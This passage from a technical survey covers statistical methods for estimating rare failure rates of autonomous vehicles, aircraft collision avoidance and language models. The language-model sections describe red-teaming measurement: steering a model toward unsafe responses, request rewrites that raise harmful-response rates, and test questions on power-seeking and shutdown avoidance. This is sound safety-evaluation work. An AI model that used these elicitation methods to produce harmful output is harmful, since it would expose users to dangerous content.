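| Lunar lander, 400 disturbances | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| F-16 autopilot, 1,200 disturbances | Diffusion | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 autopilot, 1,200 disturbances | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced more failures than the diffusion model, but they resembled almost none of the failures that occur naturally.

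### A commercial truck

These test systems are simple, as were the cars in the early studies. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The team came from Stanford University and the trucking company Torc Robotics. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. The only disturbance is an error in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position, drawn from a normal distribution that widens with distance.

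The team treats its distribution of sensor errors as the largest error that a safety specification would allow, so a truck with sensors that meet the specification should do at least as well. They did not measure the errors of a real sensor. In plain Monte Carlo runs, a standard academic driver model collided 40% of the time, while the commercial planner never did.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability | Computing cost per collision |
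|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0 | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Both trained methods also used 1,000 training runs, which took about 9 hours for adaptive stress testing and 13 hours for the diffusion model.

Each log-probability is a sum over all the time steps up to the collision, so runs of different lengths are not strictly comparable. The gap of about 1,380 means that the disturbances from adaptive stress testing were typically less likely by a factor of about 10⁶⁰⁰. The diffusion model's collisions, however, were about as likely as ordinary runs. Adaptive stress testing is supposed to find the most likely failure, but the failures it found were therefore far less likely than that.

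The team's analysis of 300 of its collisions partly explains this. To cause a crash, the adversary had to shift the other vehicle's apparent position to the left. It first shifted the position to the right, which made the run less likely and did not help cause the crash. More training might have removed the rightward shift, but the simulation software limited how long the team could train.

The 94.6% depends heavily on how the tester sets up the search. When the team tried different settings, the share of training runs that ended in a collision ranged from 3% to 100%, even though the truck and the distribution of errors stayed the same. Only the first row of the table puts a limit on the failure rate. By the rule of three, its 2,000 runs without a collision show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.15%.

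The diffusion model produced nine collisions in its 300 runs. For each one, the team calculated how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid the crash. In four cases, this exceeded 7 metres per second squared, the most the truck's brakes can deliver, so the team classified those collisions as unavoidable and the other five as planner failures. But the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so a planner that reacted earlier might have avoided the collisions classified as unavoidable.

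### The most likely failure can be a small part of the failure rate

Even a perfect search for the most likely failure would not give the failure rate. The search compares densities, and a probability is a density multiplied by the width of the region it covers. Suppose an agent has two failure modes. One is a narrow peak where the density is 10 and the width is one millionth. The other is a plateau where the density is only 0.01 but the width is 0.1:

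peak: 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001

plateau: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

Adaptive stress testing returns a run from the peak, where the density is 1,000 times higher than on the plateau. But the peak has only a hundredth of the plateau's total probability, so fixing the failures there reduces the failure rate by about 1%.

The density of a run also depends on how finely the simulator divides time. In the four-step version of the toy example, the most likely failure has a density of 0.0000085. If the simulator instead uses 16 steps, with one disturbance per step, and the agent fails when the disturbances add up to more than 16, the failure rate is still 0.0000317, but the density of the most likely failure drops to 0.00000000014.

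Lee and colleagues give densities for the near collisions they found, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the one in which the aircraft crossed during the pilot's delay. They describe this number as an unnormalised measure of likelihood. Lipkis and Agogino of NASA say such values are meaningless, even for comparing one failure with another, and worry that readers will take a tiny density as proof that a system is exceptionally safe.

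### Turning the adversary into a proposal distribution

Although the adversary doesn't measure the failure rate, it has learned where failures are, which is what importance sampling needs. Lipkis and Agogino use a trained adversary to build a proposal distribution, a method they later named *reinforcement learning-informed sampling*. Write π(s_t) for the disturbance that the adversary would choose in state s_t. If the disturbances average zero in normal operation, the proposal for each step is

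q(x_t | s_t) = ε p(x_t) + (1 − ε) p(x_t − π(s_t))

The program draws an ordinary disturbance at random and, with probability 1 − ε, adds the adversary's choice to it. The random disturbance is essential because it produces the many failures around the adversary's path as well as the path itself. Importance weights then turn the failing runs into an estimate of the failure rate.

Lipkis and Agogino tested this on a simulated aircraft that drifts towards a runway in ten steps, pushed sideways by gusts. It fails if it arrives too far to the left or right. The aircraft does not steer, so they could calculate the true failure rate, 4.02 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million test runs, the method gave an estimate of 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.38 × 10⁻¹³. Plain Monte Carlo would have needed about 20 trillion runs for the same precision.

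This adversary found both failure modes because it trained from many starting positions and learned to push the aircraft further in whichever direction it was already off course. But if two failures are possible from the same starting position, it learns only the more likely one.

One cause of the large standard error is that the method alters the gusts but draws the starting positions from the operating distribution. In about 70% of the failures that would occur naturally, the aircraft starts more than five standard deviations off the centre line. Only about six in ten million ordinary starts are that extreme, and much of the estimate depends on those few runs.

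The ordinary disturbances in the mixture also give less protection than they seem to. With ε = 0.05, no single step can have a weight above 20, but over ten steps the limit is 20¹⁰, about 10 trillion. Lipkis and Agogino acknowledge that estimates get worse in longer runs and are consistently too low when the adversary is only partly trained. They suggest also running plain Monte Carlo to get a separate upper limit. The adversary's success rate can't show whether an estimate is too low. In slides about the work, Lipkis and Agogino report that an adversary trained against the small-drone version of ACAS X caused a near collision in 97% of runs. This shows that it had learned one way to cause near collisions, but not how many other ways there were.

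Their next method avoids importance weights. Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, start from a failure that the adversary has found and make small random changes to it, as multilevel splitting does. To get a failure rate, they gradually turn the operating distribution into the distribution of failures. For a number θ between 0 and 1, they multiply the density of each run by

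exp(β d(x) / ln θ)

where d(x) is the run's miss distance, which is zero for a failure, and β is a positive constant. When θ is close to 0, the factor is close to 1 for every run, so nothing changes. As θ approaches 1, the factor falls to zero for every run that misses and stays at 1 for failures. What remains at the end is the total probability of the failures, p. The program draws many values of θ at random, measures how quickly the logarithm of the remaining probability is changing at each one, and averages these measurements to get the logarithm of p. Working with logarithms makes it easier to handle very small rates. But as with splitting, small changes may never carry a run from one failure mode to another.

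### Training the proposal itself

Training an adversary to find the most likely failure is an indirect way to get a proposal distribution. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) instead trained proposals to match the whole distribution of failures, using algorithms that resemble reinforcement learning. They used several proposals at once to cover separate failure modes.

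*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* has the same aim. A neural network takes the simulator's state as input and outputs the mean and spread of the proposal distribution for the next disturbance. The program keeps a batch of runs, each weighted by its importance weight times a smoothed version of the failure indicator. It repeatedly draws a possible replacement for each run from the current proposal. It accepts the replacement with probability w′/w, where w is the old run's weight and w′ is the new one's, or always if w′ is larger. It then retrains the network on the batch. Runs with a type of failure that the proposal produces too rarely have high weights, so they tend to stay in the batch and the network learns to produce more of them.

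The paper compares four methods on four systems, using 50,000 runs per estimate. The table shows the average size of the error over ten estimates, as a percentage of the true failure rate.

| Method | Pendulum | Car at a crossing | Aircraft collision avoidance | F-16 autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy method | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| Method of Corso, Kim and colleagues | 47% | 41% | 91% | 94% |
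| State-dependent proposals | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, and the cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates were all about half the true rate and varied very little. The state-dependent proposal covered both directions.

The team could measure these errors only because the failures are not extremely rare. All four failure rates are between 2 and 7 in 100,000, so 10 million plain runs produced a few hundred failures of each system, enough to estimate the true rates to within about 4% to 7%.

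## Can these methods measure rare failures of language-model agents?

Language models have so many users that even very rare failures can happen every day. CTV News reports that OpenAI's models passed one billion active users in 2026. If each user asks for ten responses a day, a failure that occurs once in a billion responses will occur ten times a day. Plain Monte Carlo would need 100 billion responses to measure a rate that small to within 10%.

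A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a random draw usually picks the next one. A failure can therefore be rare because it requires an unusual prompt or unusual random draws. As before, h(x) is the chance of failure from a starting condition x, which here is a prompt. The failure rate p is the average of h(x) over the prompts people send.

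A failure rate of one in a billion could mean that one prompt in a billion always causes a failure, or that every prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one. It could also mean that one prompt in a million causes a failure one time in 1,000. A tester could measure that prompt's failure probability h(x) by plain Monte Carlo, but would have to find the prompt first.

Language models are easier to test than cars in one respect. A developer can calculate the exact probability of any response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so the importance weights are always available.

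### Rare prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied rare prompts in a very simple setting. The model always chose its most likely token, so only the prompt was random. Each prompt was a string of random tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, and the rare event was the model choosing a particular target as its next token. Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion random prompts of each type through models with one, two and four layers, and picked targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method then had 65,536 runs to estimate these probabilities, too few for plain Monte Carlo to produce even one hit on average.

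Two of the methods use importance sampling, with proposals that favour the tokens most likely to produce the target. Another, a form of *activation extrapolation*, records the model's activations (the internal numbers from which it calculates the next token) for many random prompts. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so n records give n² artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial records that would produce the target.

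Importance sampling was more accurate, but it has to find a prompt that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. The probability of a particular hash is easy to work out because the function's outputs behave like random numbers, but finding an input that produces that hash is practically impossible.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest targets the search often finds no prompt and gives an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu apply multilevel splitting to the activations instead of the prompts, because activations can be changed by small amounts. This was usually less biased than pairing the parts,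 which tends to overestimate because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. However, the new method samples from a fitted model of the activations, so its accuracy depends on how well that model fits.

All of this work concerns random strings and single tokens. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about one token could filter it out. The failures that matter are more likely to involve long responses or actions in the outside world.

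### From a thousand prompts to a million

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use realistic prompts and address a different problem. When a small test has found no serious failures, they try to predict how bad the worst of the many more prompts that arrive after release will be. They measure h(x), which they call the *elicitation probability*, for each test prompt and extrapolate from the highest values.

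The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. The team assumes one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for the score

s(x) = −ln(−ln h(x))

which rises as h(x) rises. A Gumbel distribution has an exponential tail, so for high values of t

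ln P(s(x) > t) ≈ c − kt

where c and k are constants. To find the score that one prompt in n exceeds, set the probability to 1/n. This gives t ≈ (ln n + c)/k, so the score rises in a straight line as ln n grows. Undoing the logarithms, the elicitation probability hₙ that one prompt in n exceeds satisfies

−ln hₙ ≈ C / n^(1/k)

with C another constant. The team fits the straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

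As a made-up example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrank by a third, from −6 to −4, as the number of prompts grew tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. The formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst | Source |
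|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to a few prompts. If the worst test prompt had been three times as dangerous, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be one in 16. If it had been a third as dangerous, the forecast would be about one in 310. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

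Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computing, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of all harmful responses. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Many of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by factors of hundreds or thousands. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

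In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole responses and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The team also tested multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, varying the instructions that set the model's role. For questions where no instructions in the test had made the model favour the misaligned answer, the average error was 0.19 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. But a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do when acting freely.

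The longest extrapolation in these experiments covers three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion covers six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to deployments of that size, but they have not tested this, and the effect of a small error in the slope grows with the distance extrapolated. They also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment.

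Prompts other than the worst one also matter, because small chances add up. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Wang and colleagues, who used a learned danger score to find rare errors in image classifiers, apply the same approach to a population of users, a small share of whom are trying to get around the model's safety training. They aim to estimate the chance of a policy violation per turn of conversation.

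### The same request 10,000 times

Safety tests often sample only one or a few responses to each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. The requests used no tricks to get past the model's safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, always chose its most likely token, it gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

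The team used importance sampling to measure these chances with fewer responses, with a less safe version of the same model as the proposal. They made this version by *activation steering*. They subtracted the model's average activations on safe examples from its average on unsafe examples, then added a multiple of the difference to its activations as it generated responses.

Steering every token would make the importance weights very uneven, so the team also mixed in the original model's token probabilities and switched back to the original model after a chosen number of tokens. Tokens after the switch have the same probability under both models, so they don't change the weight. The team used a version of the cross-entropy method to choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point.

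The estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Angell and colleagues report measuring probabilities near one in 10,000 with 500 responses. But at that rate, the 10,000 plain responses they used for comparison would contain only one harmful response on average, and the comparison left out requests for which plain sampling had found none. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the estimates are accurate for probabilities of about one in 100 or one in 1,000, and much weaker evidence for anything rarer.

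The team also found that a prompt's failure rate can depend heavily on its wording. They had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful response rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the most dangerous rewrite. A very low failure rate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the same request will be safe in other words. The estimates can still be combined across prompts, and they provide what Jones and colleagues lacked, a practical way to measure the chance of any harmful response rather than of one fixed sentence.

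### Turning the model into its own proposal

Steering needs examples of the failure, which a tester may not have if the failure is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with a method called *Iterative Unalignment*, which uses a yes-or-no rule to define the failure and a separate *surrogate* signal to guide the search towards it. Most staged searches use a single danger score for both purposes.

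Suppose the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. Checking afterwards whether this happened is easy, but measuring how close a harmless run came to it is hard. A surrogate could simply reward a high probability of writing a delete command. This would also favour attempts that fail for lack of permission, but those only waste runs, because the yes-or-no check rejects them.

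The proposal is a copy of the original model with slightly different weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. (These are unrelated to importance weights.) The method has five steps:

1. Start with an exact copy of the model and add a small set of adjustable weights.
2. Generate a batch of 128 responses from the copy.
3. For each response y, compute the surrogate S(y) and a penalty R(y) for departing from the original model.
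4. Adjust the copy's weights to increase the average of S(y) − λR(y), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Repeat from step 2, for 300 rounds in all.
5. Freeze the copy, generate new responses, and give each one that contains the event its importance weight.

If the event is that a particular token appears somewhere in the response, the surrogate is the average logarithm of that token's probability at each step. It changes smoothly with the model's weights and gives a useful signal even if the token never appears. The penalty adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models at every step:

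R(y) = Σₜ Σᵤ qₜ(u) ln(qₜ(u)/pₜ(u))

Here pₜ(u) and qₜ(u) are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to token u at step t.

To see why a good copy saves so many runs, suppose the original gives the target token a probability of one in ten billion at each of ten steps, so the event has a probability of one in a billion. The copy raises the token's probability to 4% at each step and lowers all the others in proportion. About 28% of its responses then contain the token exactly once, and each of these has an importance weight of

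(10⁻¹⁰/0.04) × (1/0.96)⁹ ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁹

Multiplying 28% by this weight gives the correct probability, one in a billion. Responses that contain the token more than once have negligible weights. The tester needs about 260 responses for a 10% error, compared with 100 billion from the original.

In real text, the target token is much more likely after some words than others. A copy that learns to insert it in unnatural places will rarely produce the responses in which the original would have used it. The divergence penalty discourages this. Yang and colleagues could have penalised the variance of the importance weights directly, but that variance depends mostly on responses that the copy hardly ever produces, and these would usually be absent from a batch. The divergence can be measured from a batch because it depends on the responses that the copy does produce.

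The program also adjusts λ as it runs, using the effective sample size of the latest batch. It allows very uneven importance weights until a tenth of the responses contain the event, then requires more even ones.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

The team tested the method on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million weights, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. The tests covered 319 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Most required a particular token to appear in a response of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Others required three particular words or a high score from a simple profanity detector.

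The main accuracy target was for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 3/p responses to meet this target, where p is the event's probability, because with fewer it too often finds no events. For GPT-2 responses of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, that meant an average of 92 million responses. The altered copy needed about 1,100, but training it takes substantial computing time. With training included, the job took about 37 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 24 days for plain sampling, a roughly 950-fold reduction. For events this rare, the average reduction in computing time was more than 800-fold at every response length and accuracy level shown for GPT-2.

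For GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of the estimates made from only 128 responses after training were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. This is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion, though the error is far larger than 10%.

The method worked less well on the larger model and on more complicated events. With 10-token responses, it needed about four times as many responses from Gemma-2 as from GPT-2 to reach the same accuracy. It reduced computing time by up to 35-fold for three words in a fixed order and up to 11-fold for three words in any order. For the more common word combinations, training took more computing time than it saved.

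Yang and colleagues also compared their method with the Markov chain Monte Carlo method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026). That method cuts a response at a random point, has the original model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version according to a score. Reweighting the results gives the probabilities under the original model. Dorman's team had mainly studied scores such as readability, using a small model trained on children's stories. Here, Yang's team used their own surrogate as the score and gave the Markov chain method 1.38 times as much computing as their own method.

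| True events per billion responses | Estimate with altered weights | Estimate with the Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| 616,000 | 619,000 | 600,000 |
| 11,500 | 7,500 | 7,400 |
| 1,780 | 2,420 | 0 |
| 118 | 94 | 0 |
| 14.4 | 12.9 | 0 |

The Markov chain method found no events rarer than about one in 100,000, even though the standard checks on its progress could look satisfactory. The comparison covers only five events, and Yang's team did not tune the Markov chain settings for each one. They left out activation steering because it needs examples of the event.

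### What the chosen events leave out

Yang's team chose these events because their true probabilities are easy to compute. At each step of an ordinary response, the original model gives the target token some probability. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate, even from a response that never contains it. With about a million ordinary responses, the team estimated the probability of the rarest 50-token event, about four in a billion, to within 0.74%. By the same calculation, about 5,600 responses would give a 10% error.

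For single-token events, this shortcut is therefore better than the new method and needs no training. The experiments show that an altered model can be an accurate proposal, but only for events that a tester could have measured without it. An event like "the agent deleted important data" has no such shortcut and no known true rate to check the estimate against.

The choice of surrogate also becomes harder. Suppose that when an agent destroys data, it uses a delete command in half the cases and overwrites files in the other half. A surrogate that rewards only the delete command may produce a copy that almost never overwrites anything. The estimate would usually be about half the true rate, as in the toy example with failures on both sides. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can't recover failures the surrogate leaves out. In a preliminary test, they used a copy trained for one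 word to estimate the probability of events that also allowed or required other words, and the error grew as the mismatch increased.

### Agents that use tools

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have used these methods to measure very rare failures of a language-model agent that works through a task with tools. Angell and colleagues sketch how importance sampling would extend to conversations, but they did not run it. A simulated user would reply to each response, and the importance weight would be the product over the model's turns:

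w = Πₜ p(response t | conversation so far) / q(response t | conversation so far)

The simulated user's replies drop out because they have the same probabilities under both distributions. Tool-call results would drop out for the same reason if the same simulator produced them.

Long outputs are hard to handle because the number of runs needed grows roughly as e^D, where D is the total mismatch between the proposal and the ideal one. If each token adds 0.02 to D, a 50-token response has a D of 1, which is manageable. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens would have a D of 200, and e²⁰⁰ is about 10⁸⁷. Yang's method kept its advantage as responses grew from 10 to 50 tokens, but those responses are still far shorter than 10,000 tokens. A workable proposal would probably have to leave the agent's behavior unchanged for most of the run and alter only a few decisive tokens, much as dense reinforcement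 learning alters traffic only at critical moments.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that generates text only from the original model, without a separate proposal. Like multilevel splitting, the method regularly moves effort to the unfinished responses that look most likely to end in the event, based on the model's internal activations. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.

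To use this approach on an agent, a tester would have to save and copy the agent's text and the state of everything the agent can change, such as files, databases and web accounts. The activations would also have to reveal an approaching failure early enough for copying to help. And each run takes much longer than a short response. Yang's team used 38,400 responses to train each single-token proposal. If an agent's run took ten minutes, that many runs would take about 270 days one after another, and the tester would still need more runs for the estimate.

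## How far does a failure rate depend on the assumed operating conditions?

Importance sampling, splitting and learned proposals all estimate an agent's failure rate under an assumed operating distribution. More runs reduce the sampling error, but another defensible choice of distribution can give a very different failure rate. A failure rate therefore describes the agent and the operating distribution together.

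### One system, three failure rates

The tests that supported the approval of ACAS X show how large the difference can be. Lee and colleagues reprint results for one version of ACAS X and for TCAS, the system it replaces, on three sets of simulated encounters. The table gives near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters.

| Encounter set | Encounters simulated | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
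| LLCEM | 6 million | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75 million | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

ACAS X is the same in every row, but its rate on the last set is 107 times its rate on the first.

*Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) builds LLCEM, a model of US airspace, from radar data. LLCEM covers encounters between two aircraft that carry transponders, at least one of which is under air traffic control. SAVAL appears to come from AVAL, a general model of European encounters that uses radar data from before 2007.

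SA01 is a fault in an earlier version of TCAS that probably contributed to a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) explains that the SA01 model generates only "vertical chases", in which one aircraft does not follow any advice and moves up or down with the other, so the two stay at almost the same altitude. No real airspace consists only of such encounters, so the rate of 1.9 in 100 measures how well ACAS X copes with a known danger and isn't a forecast for any airline.

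An overall failure rate is an average over types of encounter. If type k makes up a share sₖ of all encounters and has a failure rate pₖ, then

p = Σ sₖ pₖ

If vertical chases made up one in 1,000 encounters, they would contribute 0.19 near collisions per 10,000 encounters at the rate in the table. If they made up one in 100, they would contribute 1.9, which is more than the whole LLCEM rate.

The formula also explains why ACAS X beats TCAS by such different margins on the three sets. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the developers ran both systems on identical encounters, so each type of encounter has the same share for both. If ACAS X had a lower rate for every type, it would do better under any mix, and only the margin would change. The margin is widest when a pilot ignores the advice. In EUROCONTROL's simulations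 of a later version, ACAS X reduced the risk by 16% to 24% when both pilots complied and by about 47% when one did not.

But ACAS X performs worse than TCAS in some encounters. EUROCONTROL found TCAS slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. SESAR, a European research programme on air traffic, found ACAS X about 1% worse above 13,500 feet against aircraft without such a system. In an airspace with enough of those encounters, TCAS would be more effective overall.

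### Safer per encounter, more dangerous per hour

TCAS looks much better in American traffic than in European traffic. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) compared results from models of US and European traffic using the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near collision when TCAS is in use divided by the probability without it. When one of the two pilots ignored TCAS's advice, the risk ratio of version 7.0 was 9.85% on the US model and 23.1% on the European one.

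They attribute part of the gap to how the aircraft fly. In the US model, 60% to 75% of aircraft in an encounter are in level flight, compared with 35% to 55% in the European model. TCAS has to estimate where the other aircraft is heading, which is harder when that aircraft suddenly climbs or descends.

With the same software and the same assumption about pilots, the US rate of near collisions is less than half the European rate per encounter but more than three times the European rate per flight hour. The US model has an encounter every 61 flight hours, while the European model has one every 431. Multiplying the encounter rate, the probability of a near collision without TCAS and the risk ratio gives about 5 near collisions per million flight hours in the United States and 1.5 in Europe. A published failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without its unit and, here, the rule for what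 counts as an encounter.

### Small errors in the assumed noise

The traffic differs in these examples, but a failure rate can also change greatly between two distributions that look almost the same. In the toy example, the agent fails when a normal disturbance X exceeds 4. If the standard deviation of X is 1.2 instead of 1, the failure rate rises from 3.2 to 43 per 100,000, a factor of 13.5. The table shows how the effect of the same 20% error in the standard deviation depends on the threshold.

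| Agent fails above | Failure rate, standard deviation 1 | Failure rate, standard deviation 1.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.8% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.043% | 13.5 |
| 5 | 0.000029% | 0.0015% | 54 |
| 6 | 0.000000099% | 0.000029% | 290 |

The density of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is proportional to e^(−x²/2σ²) at a distance x from the mean. An error in σ changes the exponent by an amount that grows with x², so it changes the density by a much larger factor in the tails than near the mean. A more reliable agent's failures lie further out in the tails, so its estimated failure rate is more sensitive to errors in σ.

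At a threshold of 4, a 1% error in σ changes the failure rate by about 18%. That is larger than the 10% sampling error that remains after 3.2 million plain Monte Carlo runs.

Measuring σ to within 1% takes only about 5,000 recorded values of X, but it helps only if X follows a normal distribution all the way out to 4, which is very hard to confirm from ordinary records. Suppose a tester has 1,000 recorded values, none above 4. Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, the tester can conclude from the rule of three only that the probability of exceeding 4 is below 0.3%, a bound about 95 times the assumed rate.

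Such records might not reveal a small amount of unusual weather or faulty equipment. Suppose one value in 1,000 comes from conditions in which the standard deviation is 3, and the rest are standard normal. The overall standard deviation rises by only 0.4%, but the failure rate nearly quadruples, to 12 per 100,000. On average, the 1,000 records contain one value from the unusual conditions, and two times in three it lies within 3 of the centre, so it doesn't stand out from the rest.

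### Where operating distributions come from

Radar and traffic records are the strongest source of data on ordinary conditions, but even large collections contain few dangerous situations. EUROCONTROL collected over 12 million flight hours of radar data for its newer European model and found about 1.6 million encounters. Of these, only 22,876 were close enough to use in the version for safety tests. EUROCONTROL's engineers still thought that real encounters with an appreciable risk of collision were too rare to test with directly.

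They therefore generated artificial near collisions. They took encounters in which the aircraft passed within half a nautical mile of each other horizontally, assumed the exact distance was a matter of chance, and produced similar encounters in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet. This is reasonable if no pilot or controller was trying to keep the aircraft apart at that range. Otherwise, real near collisions may differ from the artificial ones.

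Records also contain the effects of the system in use at the time. Some of the aircraft in the radar data had changed course in response to TCAS advice. EUROCONTROL removed those manoeuvres where it had a record of the advice, because otherwise it would have tested the new system on encounters that the old one had partly resolved.

Imitation learning uses recorded traffic to train simulated drivers that, unlike a replayed recording, can react to the agent under test. O'Kelly and colleagues chose a method that trains these drivers in simulation, because models that only copy recorded actions do badly in situations missing from the recordings. But the drivers are still rewarded for resembling ordinary traffic, which contains few examples of the moments just before a crash. The researchers also acknowledge that their highway data contain no information about how people behave around self-driving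 cars.

When there are too few records to estimate the distribution of operating conditions, experts choose it by judgement. EUROCONTROL had too few recordings of three aircraft in conflict to build a reliable model. For their three-aircraft stress tests, Lee and colleagues placed the aircraft at equal angles around a circle, all heading for its centre, and drew speeds and altitudes uniformly from chosen ranges. Simulating these encounters can reveal design faults and help compare two systems. The resulting failure rate is almost no guide to how often failures would occur in real flight, because nobody knows how often real aircraft meet like that.

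### Does a specification give an upper limit?

Warner and colleagues tested their truck with the largest sensor errors that a safety specification would allow, because real errors are expensive to measure and vary between sensors. They argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe.

That argument holds only if larger errors are more dangerous, which is often but not always true. Widening a normal distribution centred on zero makes errors larger than the standard deviation more likely and smaller ones less likely. Suppose a truck's software discards position readings that are off by more than 3 metres, tolerates errors below 2 metres, and fails if five readings in a row are between 2 and 3 metres too far to the left. With a standard deviation of 4 metres, as the specification allows, any five consecutive readings have a 3.7 in a million chance of causing a failure. With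 a sensor twice as accurate, whose standard deviation is 2 metres, the chance rises to 6.5 in a million.

Correlation between errors is probably the bigger problem. The truck study draws each step's error independently from a distribution with a mean of zero, but the collisions found by adaptive stress testing needed an error to the left that lasted for some time. Independent errors are very unlikely to produce this because they tend to cancel out, but a badly calibrated sensor could produce it in every run. In aviation, Katz and colleagues note that the errors in TCAS's estimates of another aircraft's direction are correlated over time.

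To see how much this matters, suppose an agent fails when the average of 25 errors exceeds 0.8, and each error has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the failure rate is the familiar 3.2 per 100,000. Now suppose a shared bias gives every pair of errors a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average becomes

(1 + 24 × 0.1)/25 = 0.136

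so its standard deviation is 0.37, and the failure rate rises to 1.5%, a factor of about 475. Even if each error is 30% smaller than the specification allows, the agent with correlated errors fails about 30 times as often as the supposed upper limit. For the argument to hold, the specification must also limit how long an error can persist, and the tester needs some reason to believe that smaller errors are safer for this particular agent.

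### Reusing old runs under new assumptions

A tester who changes the operating distribution doesn't always have to repeat the simulations. Suppose the old runs came from a proposal distribution q, and the new operating distribution is g. The new failure rate is

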